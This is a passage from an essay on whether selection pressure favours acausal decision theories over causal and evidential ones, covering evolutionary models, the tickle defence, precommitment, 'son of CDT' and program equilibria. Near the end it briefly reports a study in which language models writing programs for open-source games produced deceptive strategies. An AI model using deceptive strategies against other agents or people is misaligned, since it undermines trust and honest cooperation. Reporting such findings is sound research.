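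These models are directly linked to evolutionary ones. *Market Selection with an Endogenous State* (Norman, 2020) shows that, with logarithmic utility and some further conditions, traders' shares of consumption follow the replicator equation. A trader's "fitness" is the probability it assigned to the outcome that occurred.

These theorems are probably the best support for the idea that competition favours good reasoners, which is one of the premises that could fill the gap DiGiovanni identifies. But the market in these theorems selects for accurate beliefs and patience. The state of the world in that market does not depend on how any trader reasons, so a CDT trader and an EDT trader with the same beliefs and preferences will buy the same securities. They would still disagree in Newcomb's problem, even if their beliefs were accurate.

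### Acting as if one had updated

Evolution shapes how organisms respond to what they perceive. *The Evolution of Bayesian Updating*, by the philosopher Samir Okasha, examines which responses evolution favours. In his example, an animal is looking for food where there may be a snake or a leopard. The table gives the number of offspring the animal gains from each action, with the probability of each situation in brackets.

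| Action | No predator (1/2) | Snake (1/3) | Leopard (1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Climb a tree | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Flee | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Without further information, the animal does best to stay put, which yields 5 offspring on average. Suppose it now hears an alarm whenever there is a predator, but the alarm is the same for both kinds. An animal that ignores the alarm still averages 5 offspring. One that flees to guarantee at least one offspring averages 5.67. A Bayesian animal infers from the alarm that the predator is a snake with probability 2/3, so it expects 8/3 offspring from climbing and 4/3 from fleeing. It therefore climbs, and averages 6.33 overall.

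Okasha proves that this holds generally. A policy's expected output is a sum over signals, where each term is the probability of the signal times the expected output of the act the policy prescribes after it. We can maximise each term separately, so the best policy picks the act with the highest expected output given each signal. An agent that updated its beliefs on the signal and then maximised expected output would do the same.

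Selection here acts on whole policies, but this does not show that evolution favours UDT, because CDT and EDT agents that hear the alarm and update on it will climb too. The proof also assumes that the animal's payoff after one signal does not depend on what it would do after another. Omega's coin flip violates this assumption, since the payment on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. Okasha says that his framework does not deal with the complexities raised by causal decision theory.

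The animal can follow the best policy through a simple habit, such as climbing whenever it hears an alarm, without being a Bayesian in any deeper sense or having anything like beliefs about snakes. Okasha leaves open when evolution would produce real Bayesians and when it would produce creatures that only act like them.

### When a whole lineage shares its luck

Okasha's result also depends on expected output being the right measure of evolutionary success. This requires a large population whose members face independent risks. The risk of meeting a snake may well be independent from one animal to the next, but a harsh winter affects them all.

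In a biological version of the earlier bet, a bold type of organism leaves two offspring after heads and none after tails, while a cautious type averages 1.2 after heads and 0.8 after tails. With a 60% chance of heads, the bold type averages 1.2 offspring and the cautious type 1.04. If each organism has its own coin and both types are numerous, the bold type grows by about 20% a generation and soon outnumbers the cautious type. The earlier all-in bettors died out even with separate coins, because each kept its whole fortune on a single coin. The bold type avoids this because its gains are divided among offspring that each have a new coin.

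If a single coin flip determines the outcome for every organism, the first tails wipes out the bold type, while the cautious type grows by about 2% a generation over the long run. So each type wins under one arrangement, although the expected number of offspring per organism is the same in both.

Robson and McNamara independently showed that when organisms share some of their risk, those that violate expected utility theory can outcompete those that obey it. Grafen and Curry replied that the theory still works if we measure each organism's output of offspring relative to the population average. Suppose one coin toss, with a 60% chance of heads, determines how many offspring every organism has. Bold organisms have 2 after heads and none after tails, while cautious ones have 1.2 after heads and 0.8 after tails. In an evenly mixed population, the average is 1.6 after heads and 0.4 after tails.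 The bold type's expected relative output is then 0.6 × 2/1.6 = 0.75, and the cautious type's is 0.6 × 1.2/1.6 + 0.4 × 0.8/0.4 = 1.25, which correctly favours caution. Okasha doubts that real organisms could aim at relative output, because it depends on what the rest of the population is doing.

Agents with the same decision procedure might share risks, because a predictor that misjudges the procedure could misjudge all of them at once.

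### Letting decision rules compete

A rule that does well in one game may do badly in another, so *Smart Transformations* (Galeazzi and Franke, 2015) tests rules on many games at once. The competitors are ways of representing payoffs. One type of player looks at the payoffs as they are, while another looks at how much it would regret each choice. Galeazzi and Franke average each type's results over the class of symmetric two-player games with two acts each, then use the averages as payoffs in a "meta-game" that they can analyse with the usual models of evolution. They found that minimising regret can outperform maximising payoffs, if agents who are radically uncertain about their opponent choose cautiously.

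A made-up game illustrates how minimising regret could help. Act X pays 10 if the other player also chooses X, and 1 otherwise. Act Y always pays 2. A maximin player, which picks the act with the best worst-case payoff, chooses Y. A regret minimiser, which picks the act with the smallest maximum regret, chooses X, because it could miss out on 8 by choosing Y but only 1 by choosing X. When two regret minimisers meet, they get 10 each. When a regret minimiser meets a maximin player, it gets 1 and the maximin player gets 2. If players meet at random, regret minimisers do better on average once they make up more than a ninth of the population.

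One could run the same kind of contest between CDT, EDT and FDT, but the result would again depend on which problems it included, how common they were, and which other types were present.

### Conditions for selecting a decision theory

For competition to select a decision theory, as opposed to a belief, a utility function or a habit, four conditions have to hold:

1. Agents in the population follow different theories. Alchian's race is only between those who enter it, so a theory that nobody follows cannot spread, however well it would do.
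2. Successors inherit the theory, and not merely a behaviour that it recommends. If a family passes on only a habit of taking one box, the habit may spread, but it will be no help in a problem without boxes. In markets it is unclear what inheritance would even consist of, and Blume and Easley find no clear counterpart there to genetic transmission.
3. The theory changes what its followers do often enough, and by enough, to outweigh its costs. Doubling one's wealth in a Newcomblike problem is worth about 34 rounds of growth at 2%. An agent that gave up this growth in order to follow a more demanding theory would have to meet such a problem more often than once in 34 rounds.
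4. The resources that the theory brings in go to agents who carry it. If an employee takes one box and hands the million to the firm, and the firm spends it on hiring two-boxers, then one-boxing has paid off without spreading.

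## How often real situations separate the theories

Whether an acausal theory can gain its followers enough resources to spread depends on how common Newcomblike problems are. Soares argues in *Newcomblike problems are the norm* that they come up all the time, and that perfect predictors and exact copies, which people almost never meet, are only the clearest examples. People leak information about how they will decide through their faces, posture, tone of voice and routines, and others use it when deciding how to treat them. This makes the situation Newcomblike even if the information is unreliable, as long as a person who was going to act differently would have leaked something different.

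When Soares worked at Google, he sometimes needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project. He pitched it to each lead differently, based on what he thought would appeal to them. He thinks this put the leads in Newcomblike scenarios. But a lead who likes the pitch will probably approve the project whether they follow CDT or FDT. Soares concedes that in many such situations other people's knowledge affects the payoffs too little to matter.

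Others also disagree about how often such cases arise. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) says that Newcomb-like problems are fairly common. The talk abstract *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* says that cases where the theories disagree are rare, and that we can often deal with them by describing the problem differently. DiGiovanni does this with three of Soares's examples.

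### Faces, bluffs and a job interview

Soares's main example is trustworthiness. People judge strangers almost instantly, partly from tiny facial expressions that the strangers cannot control. Soares knows at least two unreliable people who cannot hold down a job and blame bad luck. Each time they let someone down, they believe it is their best option, but they cannot seem reliable while being unreliable. A CDT agent could make the same mistake by reasoning that, whatever its face has already revealed, it may as well cheat.

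DiGiovanni thinks the link here is causal. Seriously considering the betrayal seems to produce the telltale expression, so an agent that wants people to trust it has an ordinary causal reason not to consider betrayal. Untrustworthy people cheat more often, but an agent that already knows its own trustworthiness learns little more about it from its own act.

The next example is bluffing in poker and in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Players unintentionally reveal their intentions and try to read everyone else's. DiGiovanni interprets keeping a poker face as just a way of causing opponents to believe something that benefits the player, which a CDT agent will do as readily as anyone. Chris Leong, a commenter on DiGiovanni's essay, objects that trying to look like a player who won't fold is not the same as being one. DiGiovanni replies that being that kind of player is a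 habit people build up over time, and that this habit causes others to react as they do. Leong may be right that being such a player is more convincing than pretending to be one. In that case selection would favour the habit, but followers of either theory could have it.

Soares gives payoffs for the job interview. A candidate who looks confident gets the job, worth $100,000, whether they act boldly or timidly. A candidate who looks shy gets nothing for acting timidly and loses $10 for acting boldly, because the interviewer laughs at them. People look shy if they know they are going to be timid, and confident if they know they are going to be bold. During the interview, a CDT candidate reasons that timidity can't do worse than boldness and might save $10. But they knew they would reason this way, so they looked shy from the start and don't get the job.

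Soares accepts that a CDT agent who saw the interview coming would commit to being bold, but says it would then have to use something other than causal reasoning in the interview itself. DiGiovanni calls this misleading because the commitment removes timidity from the agent's options, which means the agent never has to act against CDT. The commitment also works causally, by changing how the candidate comes across. A candidate who made no commitment and already looks shy cannot undo that first impression by acting boldly.

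If both candidates resolve to be bold, both get the job, so selection favors neither theory. The theories lead to different results in the interview only for a candidate who has made no resolution and cannot tell what impression it is making.

### The tickle defence

DiGiovanni's reading of the first and third examples relies on the tickle defence, an argument philosophers devised to defend EDT against the smoking lesion case, where EDT seems to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure. In the version in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Abstaining without cancer has a utility of 0, smoking adds 1 and cancer subtracts 10. The agent assigns cancer a probability of 0.8 if it smokes and 0.2 if it abstains. EDT's formula gives smoking an expected utility of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and abstaining 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so EDT seems to favour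 abstaining.

The defence goes as follows:

1. The gene makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke.
2. The agent can tell before it decides whether it has this desire, which is the "tickle".
3. The desire is evidence that the agent has the gene, and the agent takes this into account straight away.
4. Once it has done so, its act is no further evidence: P(gene | act and desire) = P(gene | desire).
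5. Cancer is therefore equally likely whether the agent smokes or abstains, and EDT agrees with CDT.

Suppose the agent notices the desire and puts the probability of cancer at 0.8 whether or not it smokes. The expected value of smoking is still −7, but the expected value of abstaining is now 0.8 × (−10) = −8, so the EDT agent smokes.

Ellery Eells extended the argument to Newcomb's problem by replacing the tickle with a "metatickle", the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires (Huttegger 2023, *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*). Eells assumed that anything that lets a predictor forecast a rational agent's choice must work through those beliefs and desires. An agent who knows them learns nothing more about the prediction from its choice, so even an EDT agent takes both boxes. This protects EDT from the charge of giving bad advice, but it also removes the one-boxing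 that selection might have rewarded.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) retells a story in which an oracle called Cassandra predicts the choices of game-show contestants with 99% accuracy. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no new evidence about the box, and Neal concludes that she isn't facing a Newcomb problem.

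Neal nevertheless thinks that someone could stage a genuine Newcomb problem with today's technology. The predictor would sort people into categories and look up how often each category had taken one box in the past. Participants who didn't know which categories mattered could still treat their own choice as evidence of the prediction. An accuracy of 80% would be more than enough, since the theories already conflict when accuracy is just above 50%. Neal doubts that anyone will ever do this, for practical, ethical and financial reasons.

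### Where the defence fails

The defence assumes that agents know their own beliefs and desires. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post about a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, objects that decision theory does not require this, because an agent can consistently choose the act with the highest expected utility without any such knowledge. Many psychological theories also hold that desires people are unaware of often drive what they do. DiGiovanni does not assume perfect introspection, and claims only that the job candidate probably has enough to cancel any non-causal effect that would matter to the choice.

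How much self-knowledge it takes to stop EDT from recommending boldness depends on the stakes. In Soares's interview, boldness risks $10 for a chance at $100,000. Under EDT, a candidate who can't tell how it looks should be bold even if bold candidates are only 0.01 percentage points more likely to look confident. Only nearly perfect self-knowledge would remove a link that small. If a laughing interviewer cost the candidate $10,000 instead, the difference might have to be 10 percentage points, and moderate self-knowledge could be enough. DiGiovanni's reply is therefore weakest when the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, as in Newcomb's problem.

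The defence also assumes that the common cause does not affect how the agent reasons. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) notes that Eells thought the cause could not work by changing the agent's decision rule. But two copies of a program are linked by their shared decision rule. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which an agent can see that its opponent has the same source code, but can find out what the code does only by deciding. Knowing its own beliefs and desires doesn't tell this agent what it or its copy will do, so its choice is still evidence of what its copy will do. Ahmed rejects most supposed real-life Newcomb problems, but accepts some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

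Even an agent with good self-knowledge might not finish deliberating. Huttegger describes a difficulty that the philosopher Brian Skyrms found. Suppose an EDT agent leans towards taking one box. As it becomes surer of its choice, the choice carries less evidence, and the extra $1,000 becomes more tempting. But once it wavers, its choice carries more evidence again, and taking one box looks better. The agent can get stuck almost, but never completely, certain that it will take one box.

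Huttegger shows that deliberation ends in two-boxing if the correlation keeps fading as the agent learns about its own inclinations and does not return when the agent wavers. On this account, EDT and CDT conflict only when an agent expects not to be fully effective. This exception could be large in practice, since real agents often have to choose before they have thought everything through.

### Agents that run as software

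The argument that Newcomblike problems are common is stronger for software than for people. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's source code or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). AI systems might therefore often face situations that humans rarely face.

But copies are not always exact. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes that a copy of an AI agent may share only its weights, or also its system prompt or its entire conversation so far. Two agents with the same weights but different instructions may choose differently. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) reports that agents from the same model family already commonly interact. But exact copies rarely meet, because they would need the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompts.

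Kundu and colleagues also gave nine language models a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar the other player was. Six always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker. These models therefore behave differently when told about a possible link, and selection could act on that difference. But three models, including Gemini 3 Flash, sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, so some of this cooperation may have little to do with any real link between the players.

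Another agent could also predict a program by reading its code or running it in advance. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reported that mutual code-reading had yet to find practical applications. Running the program in advance does not necessarily separate the theories either. Neal considers a predictor who simulates a participant in enough detail that the participant cannot tell whether they are the original or the simulation. If they are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If the participant has a probability *p* of being the simulation and cares only about the original's winnings, taking one box causes an expected gain of *p* × $1,000,000 and an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × $1,000. CDT therefore recommends taking one box once *p* exceeds about 0.1%. A CDT program that suspected it was running in such a test could reason the same way.

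### How common is common enough?

Selection may not favour acausal agents even when a Newcomblike problem is common. Yudkowsky, in *Newcomblike decision problems*, suggests that voting is perhaps the most realistic example. An EDT agent may see its decision to vote as evidence that many similar people will vote too, while a CDT agent considers only the effect of its own vote. But if their candidate wins, supporters who stayed at home gain as much as those who voted, without the effort of voting.

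Neither Soares nor DiGiovanni estimates how often an agent would meet a problem where acausal reasoning helps. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that one in 10,000 of an agent's dealings is Newcomblike, and that by one-boxing there it earns half a typical dealing's income more than its CDT rivals do. Its advantage is 0.5/10,000, or 0.005% of its income. If it spends 0.01% of its income on the extra reasoning, including watching for predictors and copies, it ends up 0.005% behind its rivals.

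Let *f* be the share of dealings that are Newcomblike, *g* the gain in each as a fraction of a typical dealing's income, and *c* the fraction of total income that acausal reasoning uses up whether or not a dealing is Newcomblike. Acausal reasoning raises net income if *f* × *g* > *c*, so the break-even frequency is *c*/*g*. Here that is 0.0001/0.5, or one dealing in 5,000.

| Newcomblike dealings | Gain from one-boxing | Net of the 0.01% cost |
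|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0005% | −0.0095% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005% | −0.005% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | +0.04% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | +0.49% |

If each type multiplies in proportion to its net income, the ratio of acausal to CDT agents halves in about 14,000 generations when one dealing in 10,000 separates the theories, and doubles in about 140 generations when one in 100 does.

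The break-even point also depends on what the rivals can do. If CDT agents secured nine tenths of the same gains by committing in advance, acausal agents would need one dealing in 500 to be Newcomblike to break even. If rivals could not commit, and an acausal agent could recognise Newcomblike dealings easily enough to cut its standing overhead to 0.001%, it would need only one in 50,000.

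## How causal decision theorists gain by committing in advance

DiGiovanni relies on commitments to cancel the one-boxers' advantage, but these commitments don't require acausal reasoning. A CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem has a causal reason to commit to taking one box, as long as it does so before the predictor acts.

### Before and after the scan

Suppose a CDT agent learns at 7:00 that a predictor with 99% accuracy will scan its brain at 7:30 and offer it the boxes at 8:00. If the agent does nothing, it will take both boxes and the predictor will probably foresee this, so its expected payoff is $11,000. It could instead hire a guard to stop it from touching the transparent box. The scan would reveal this, raising the agent's expected payoff to $990,000. Hiring the guard causes the improvement, so by CDT's own formula it is worth $979,000, and the agent should pay any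 fee below that.

By 7:45 the scan is over, so hiring a guard can no longer affect whether the opaque box contains $1 million. The guard would only make the agent leave $1,000 behind, so CDT advises against hiring one even for free.

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft that argues for LDT, points out that after paying for a guard at 7:00, the agent would pay again at 7:45 to send the guard away. A good predictor would foresee this and leave the box empty, so a guard who takes bribes is no use. The draft counts this reversal of preferences against CDT as a theory of rationality. The reversal matters for selection because a CDT agent may have to spend money on guards or contracts where an LDT agent would take one box without them.

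EDT agents sometimes need commitments too. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a case devised by Frank Arntzenius. Someone may bet on each of ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor announces whether the bettor will win or lose it. A CDT agent ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees every time and expects to gain $7 over the series. An EDT agent would rather win $2 than $1 if told it will win, and would rather lose $1 than $2 if told it will lose. Either way, it bets on the Red Sox, so it expects to lose $7 over the series. But if it can bind itself before the announcements, it will commit to betting on the Yankees and do as well as the CDT agent.

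### Son of CDT

An agent that can rewrite its own code can prepare for many problems at once, whereas one that hires a guard for each problem has to know that the problem is coming. Suppose a CDT agent gains the ability to rewrite its code at 7:00. According to Arbital, it will write a successor that one-boxes whenever the predictor's information about it comes from after 7:00, and two-boxes whenever the information is older. Logical decision theorists call this successor "son of CDT".

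The table compares it with a CDT agent that cannot rewrite itself and with an LDT agent. The choice comes at 9:00 in every case.

| Situation | CDT | Son of CDT | LDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor scanned the agent at 8:00 | two boxes | one box | one box |
| Predictor scanned the agent at 6:00 | two boxes | two boxes | one box |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy made at 8:00 | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
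| Prisoner's Dilemma with a copy made at 6:00 | defects | defects | cooperates |

The second row is odd because a good predictor might work out at 6:00 that the agent was going to rewrite itself at 7:00, and even what it would write. But at 7:00 the agent reasons that nothing it writes can change a prediction based on the earlier scan, so programming its successor to one-box in that case would seem to give up $1,000. The successor therefore two-boxes, as the predictor foresaw, and averages $11,000, while an LDT agent averages $990,000.

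The last row is similar. A copy made at 6:00 also rewrites itself at 7:00 and arrives at the same new code. The two successors therefore run identical programs, yet each defects and gets 4 instead of 7.

If a son of CDT builds further agents, they keep the same cut-off, which is the time when the original CDT agent wrote the code. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes that moment as having "magical significance" for all of them.

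### Programs that read each other's code

Software agents can also commit by letting others read their code. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then chooses an action. In 1984, McAfee proposed a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, now known as CliqueBot, that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

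With the payoffs used earlier, a player who submits CliqueBot against CliqueBot gets 7. CliqueBot defects against any other program, so a player who submits a different one gets at most 4. Neither player can gain by switching programs. Moshe Tennenholtz, who studied such games in 2004, called this a program equilibrium.

A CDT agent deciding what to submit can make this calculation without acausal reasoning, because the other program will read and respond to its submission. DiGiovanni makes this point against Critch, who in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) called CDT inadequate for describing programs that reason about each other's code. Arbital also describes a CDT agent defecting against a program that would cooperate with cooperators, but that agent is choosing an act when the other program may already have moved. As with the brain scan,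 CDT's advice depends on whether the agent chooses before or after the other party looks.

CliqueBot is fragile. Critch notes that adding a comment to one copy's code, which changes nothing about how it runs, would be enough to make the other copy defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaced the comparison of code with a search for proofs. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots might seem stuck, each waiting for the other, but they cooperate:

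1. Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If *P* has a proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes *P* true.
3. The proof system can follow step 2 itself, so it proves "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that proves this about a statement also proves the statement.
5. So *P* has a proof, and both FairBots find it and cooperate.

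This works even if the two programs look different, and a FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But a FairBot also cooperates with a program that would cooperate even if it defected, so it gets 7 when it could have had 10. A refinement called PrudentBot defects against such programs but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since formalized the theory of programs that can search only for proofs of limited length. They used Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

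Proofs about the other program may be infeasible if it is a large neural network, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Running the other program is often easier. One program they discuss cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends after 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain always cooperates, and every program further up copies that move. A program that always defects gets 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 4 = 4.3 against this program, which is less than it would get from mutual cooperation.

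Duclaux and colleagues also studied programs with only partial information about their opponents. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, the replicator equation selected more cooperation when transparency was higher. This selection acts on the programs, and a CDT designer has as much reason as an LDT designer to submit programs that do well. Designers may also submit less friendly programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found that language models writing programs for such games produced deceptive strategies as well as cooperative ones.

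### Alice and Bob

Soares argues that LDT agents can do without such devices. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* addresses the suggestion that groups of agents will often pass up certain gains because one member or another would veto each trade. Soares answers that smart agents would accept trades that hurt one of them and then compensate the loser, and that LDT agents wouldn't even need the compensation.

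Soares gives an example with two traders, Alice and Bob. The market will offer them one of two trades, with equal probability. In the first, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and in the second their payoffs are swapped. They are not allowed to pay each other. If both agree to accept whichever trade is offered, each expects 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1 = $499,999.50. But once the first trade is offered, Bob can only lose by accepting it. A CDT agent in his position would refuse unless something bound it to accept, and so would an EDT agent that had updated on which trade was offered. Soares thinks that LDT agents would accept.

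DiGiovanni answers that a CDT agent could commit in advance to accepting. One might object that LDT agents can cooperate without having foreseen the situation. DiGiovanni replies that if Bob committed to LDT beforehand, he has no advantage over a CDT agent that also committed beforehand. If he adopts LDT only when the trade arrives, the objector has to explain why Bob's decision and Alice's should be so closely linked that each determines the other. Following the same theory would not link them that closely.

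The first half of this answer seems to overlook that Bob might have been an LDT agent all along. He would then have needed no special foresight, while a CDT agent would have needed a contract or a rewritten decision procedure. The second half is stronger. Bob gains from his willingness to lose $1 only if Alice would have been equally willing in his place. If she is a CDT agent with no contract, she would have refused, and Bob's willingness earns him nothing. Soares assumes that the traders know the odds and can agree on a plan. If they can also sign a contract, two CDT agents would each pay up to $499,999.50 for one, and could probably get it for much less.

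### Commitment or conversion?

A commenter called interstice objected that DiGiovanni had conceded the point in replying, because if CDT agents keep up by committing to act like LDT agents, there is selection pressure towards acausal decision theories. On this argument, a CDT agent that foresees a Newcomblike problem will commit to LDT's answer, and one that foresees no particular problem still has reason to commit to such answers in general. A CDT agent that makes neither commitment can expect to gather fewer resources than an LDT agent.

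Chris Leong similarly argued that if CDT agents often turn themselves into LDT or FDT agents, it seems broadly accurate to say that CDT has lost the competition. Leong considers the difference between son of CDT and LDT usually a technicality. Vladimir Nesov added that whatever adopts a decision theory probably did not clearly follow CDT before, so the first definite theory it follows could be a successor to FDT.

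DiGiovanni replied that a committed agent acts like an LDT agent only where its commitment influences how others predict or treat it. It has no incentive to do so elsewhere, for instance in a one-shot counterfactual mugging it could not prepare for. DiGiovanni compared it to a consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their results, who follows strict rules because people who follow them get better results but is still a consequentialist.

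The disagreement depends partly on how the agent commits. Meacham distinguishes two meanings of "binding". The agent may have an extra option, such as signing a contract, that settles what will happen later, or it may just decide on a plan and have the willpower to carry it out. A CDT agent can sign a contract and still follow CDT, but it cannot one-box through willpower alone, because at 8:00 it would be freely choosing an act that CDT rejects.

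The effect of selection also depends on what successors inherit. If a firm signs contracts, the firms that copy it may inherit CDT along with the practice of signing contracts, and DiGiovanni's description fits. If an agent rewrites its code, its copies inherit son of CDT, and Leong is right that plain CDT has disappeared. Son of CDT is partly acausal, since it takes only one box even when its choice can no longer affect what the boxes contain. But it isn't LDT, and the difference matters wherever accurate predictors use information from before the rewrite.

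In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends "policy-based causal decision theory", which is hard to classify as either causal or acausal. It keeps CDT's causal account of how choices matter, but evaluates whole policies, which predictors and simulations may respond to. An agent that follows it sometimes ignores what it has observed, and Barnett argues that this is a virtue when the agent needs to give others reliable assurances. Such an agent would not need to make a separate commitment for each problem.

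interstice also accused DiGiovanni of inconsistency, for saying both that CDT agents can commit to act like LDT agents and that they may still end up in destructive conflicts over how to divide things. DiGiovanni replied that LDT agents may end up in such conflicts too. Arbital gives an example in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the split, with both getting nothing after a rejection. The proposer would like to be known for never offering more than $1, and the responder for rejecting anything under $9. If both commit before learning of the other's commitment, they get nothing. A commitment to a fair split doesn't help much either if the other side has already committed to a greedy demand without seeing it. DiGiovanni doubts that competition favours committing to fairness in such cases, even if it favours commitments that others can see in time.

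### What commitments cannot reach

Some philosophers hold that a decision theory is not at fault if its followers do badly only when they cannot commit in advance. Meacham rejects this principle, and also shows that it would not fully defend CDT. If the predictor makes its prediction before the agent is born, even a CDT agent with perfect powers of commitment cannot influence the prediction. The agent takes both boxes and usually gets only $1,000.

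Acausal agents therefore keep an advantage over CDT agents that commit. How large it is can be estimated from how often the CDT agents manage to bind themselves in time. Let *b* be the share of their Newcomb problems for which they do, and *k* what they spend on binding per problem, including on commitments that turn out to be unnecessary. With a 99% accurate predictor, they fall short of one-boxers by an average of:

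(1 − *b*) × $979,000 + *k*

| Share bound in time | Cost of binding per problem | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $979,000 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $490,500 |
| 90% | $1,000 | $98,900 |
| 99.9% | $100 | $1,079 |

Unforeseen problems lower *b* for agents that rely on contracts, because they can't draft a contract for a problem they haven't imagined. Such problems matter much less to an agent that can rewrite itself, because its new code can cover problems it hasn't foreseen. The problems it fails to cover are mainly those where the prediction relies on information from before the rewrite. These predictions may also be less accurate. If they were right only 60% of the time, the average loss per uncovered problem would fall from $979,000 to $199,000.

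Binding may also use up resources or create risks. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that cryptographic systems can enforce commitments between programs but introduce security risks. A commitment without exceptions can also lead to a worse outcome. An agent that has bound itself to take one box will leave $1,000 behind even if the predictor is a fraud. An LDT agent that discovered the fraud in time would take both boxes. A CDT agent could write a similar exception into its commitment, but only if it considered the possibility of fraud beforehand.

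LDT agents avoid these costs only if others can tell how they will behave. If Alice can't tell whether Bob follows LDT, she may want a contract from him whatever theory he follows.

CDT agents with suitable preferences can also get some of the same gains without committing to anything. *On Functional Decision Theory* imagines a CDT agent that cares about its copy as much as about itself, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, it adds the two payoffs together. If the copy cooperates, cooperating yields 14 in total and defecting 11. If the copy defects, cooperating yields 11 and defecting 8. The agent therefore cooperates, without treating its choice as evidence of anything. (Caring just over half as much about the copy as about itself would be enough.) Similarly, a proud agent that would rather suffer exposure than pay a blackmailer has little to fear from blackmailers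 who know this. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but the essay claims that problems of that kind practically never arise in a world like ours.

Inheritance can shrink the gap further. An individual can't influence a prediction made before its birth, but its parent or designer may have been able to. A CDT designer who expects a predictor to inspect its work has a causal reason to build an agent that takes one box. Later generations keep the original cut-off, so predictors trying to predict a distant descendant will probably rely on information from after that cut-off. A son of CDT will respond to those predictions as an LDT agent would.

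## Selection when similar agents meet each other

Cooperation can also spread without commitments or predictors in a population where cooperators tend to meet one another. This is the strongest formal case that competition favours acausal agents. In such a population, the formula for a type's success has the same form as EDT's formula for expected utility.

### Fitness when partners are not random

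Skyrms (1994), in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, made this connection. Imagine a large population whose members pair up to play a game, with payoffs measured in offspring. The fitness of a strategy *A* is:

F(*A*) = Σ P(*B* | *A*) × π(*A*, *B*)

The sum runs over the strategies *B* that a partner might play. π(*A*, *B*) is the payoff from playing *A* against *B*, and P(*B* | *A*) is the proportion of *A*-players' partners who play *B*. If pairs form at random, P(*B* | *A*) is *B*'s share of the population, so every strategy faces the same mix of partners. If agents tend to meet others who play the same strategy, cooperators are more likely than defectors to have a partner who cooperates.

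This formula weights each partner by its probability given the strategy, just as EDT weights each outcome by its probability given the act. Skyrms took the formula from *The Logic of Decision* (1965), in which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out what is now called EDT. The formula for random pairing looks more like Lewis's version of CDT, which uses the same probabilities for every act.

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: 7 each if both cooperate, 4 each if both defect, and 10 for a lone defector against 1 for a lone cooperator. Let *p* be the share of cooperators in the population. Suppose that a fraction *r* of each agent's meetings is with its own type and the rest are random. A cooperator then meets another cooperator with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*, and a defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − *r*)*p*. Their average payoffs are:

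Cooperators: 1 + 6 × [*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*]

Defectors: 4 + 6 × (1 − *r*)*p*

The difference is 6*r* − 3, so cooperators outgrow defectors exactly when *r* is greater than one half, regardless of how common cooperators are initially. The table shows the averages when 10% of the population cooperates.

| Share of meetings with own type (*r*) | Cooperators' average | Defectors' average |
|---|---|---|
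| 0 | 1.60 | 4.60 |
| 0.4 | 3.76 | 4.36 |
| 0.5 | 4.30 | 4.30 |
| 0.6 | 4.84 | 4.24 |
| 1 | 7.00 | 4.00 |

An EDT agent playing a similar agent cooperates if their choices match more than three quarters of the time. This is equivalent to the threshold of *r* = 1/2 in a population split evenly between the types, because partners then match half the time through assortment and another quarter of the time by chance.

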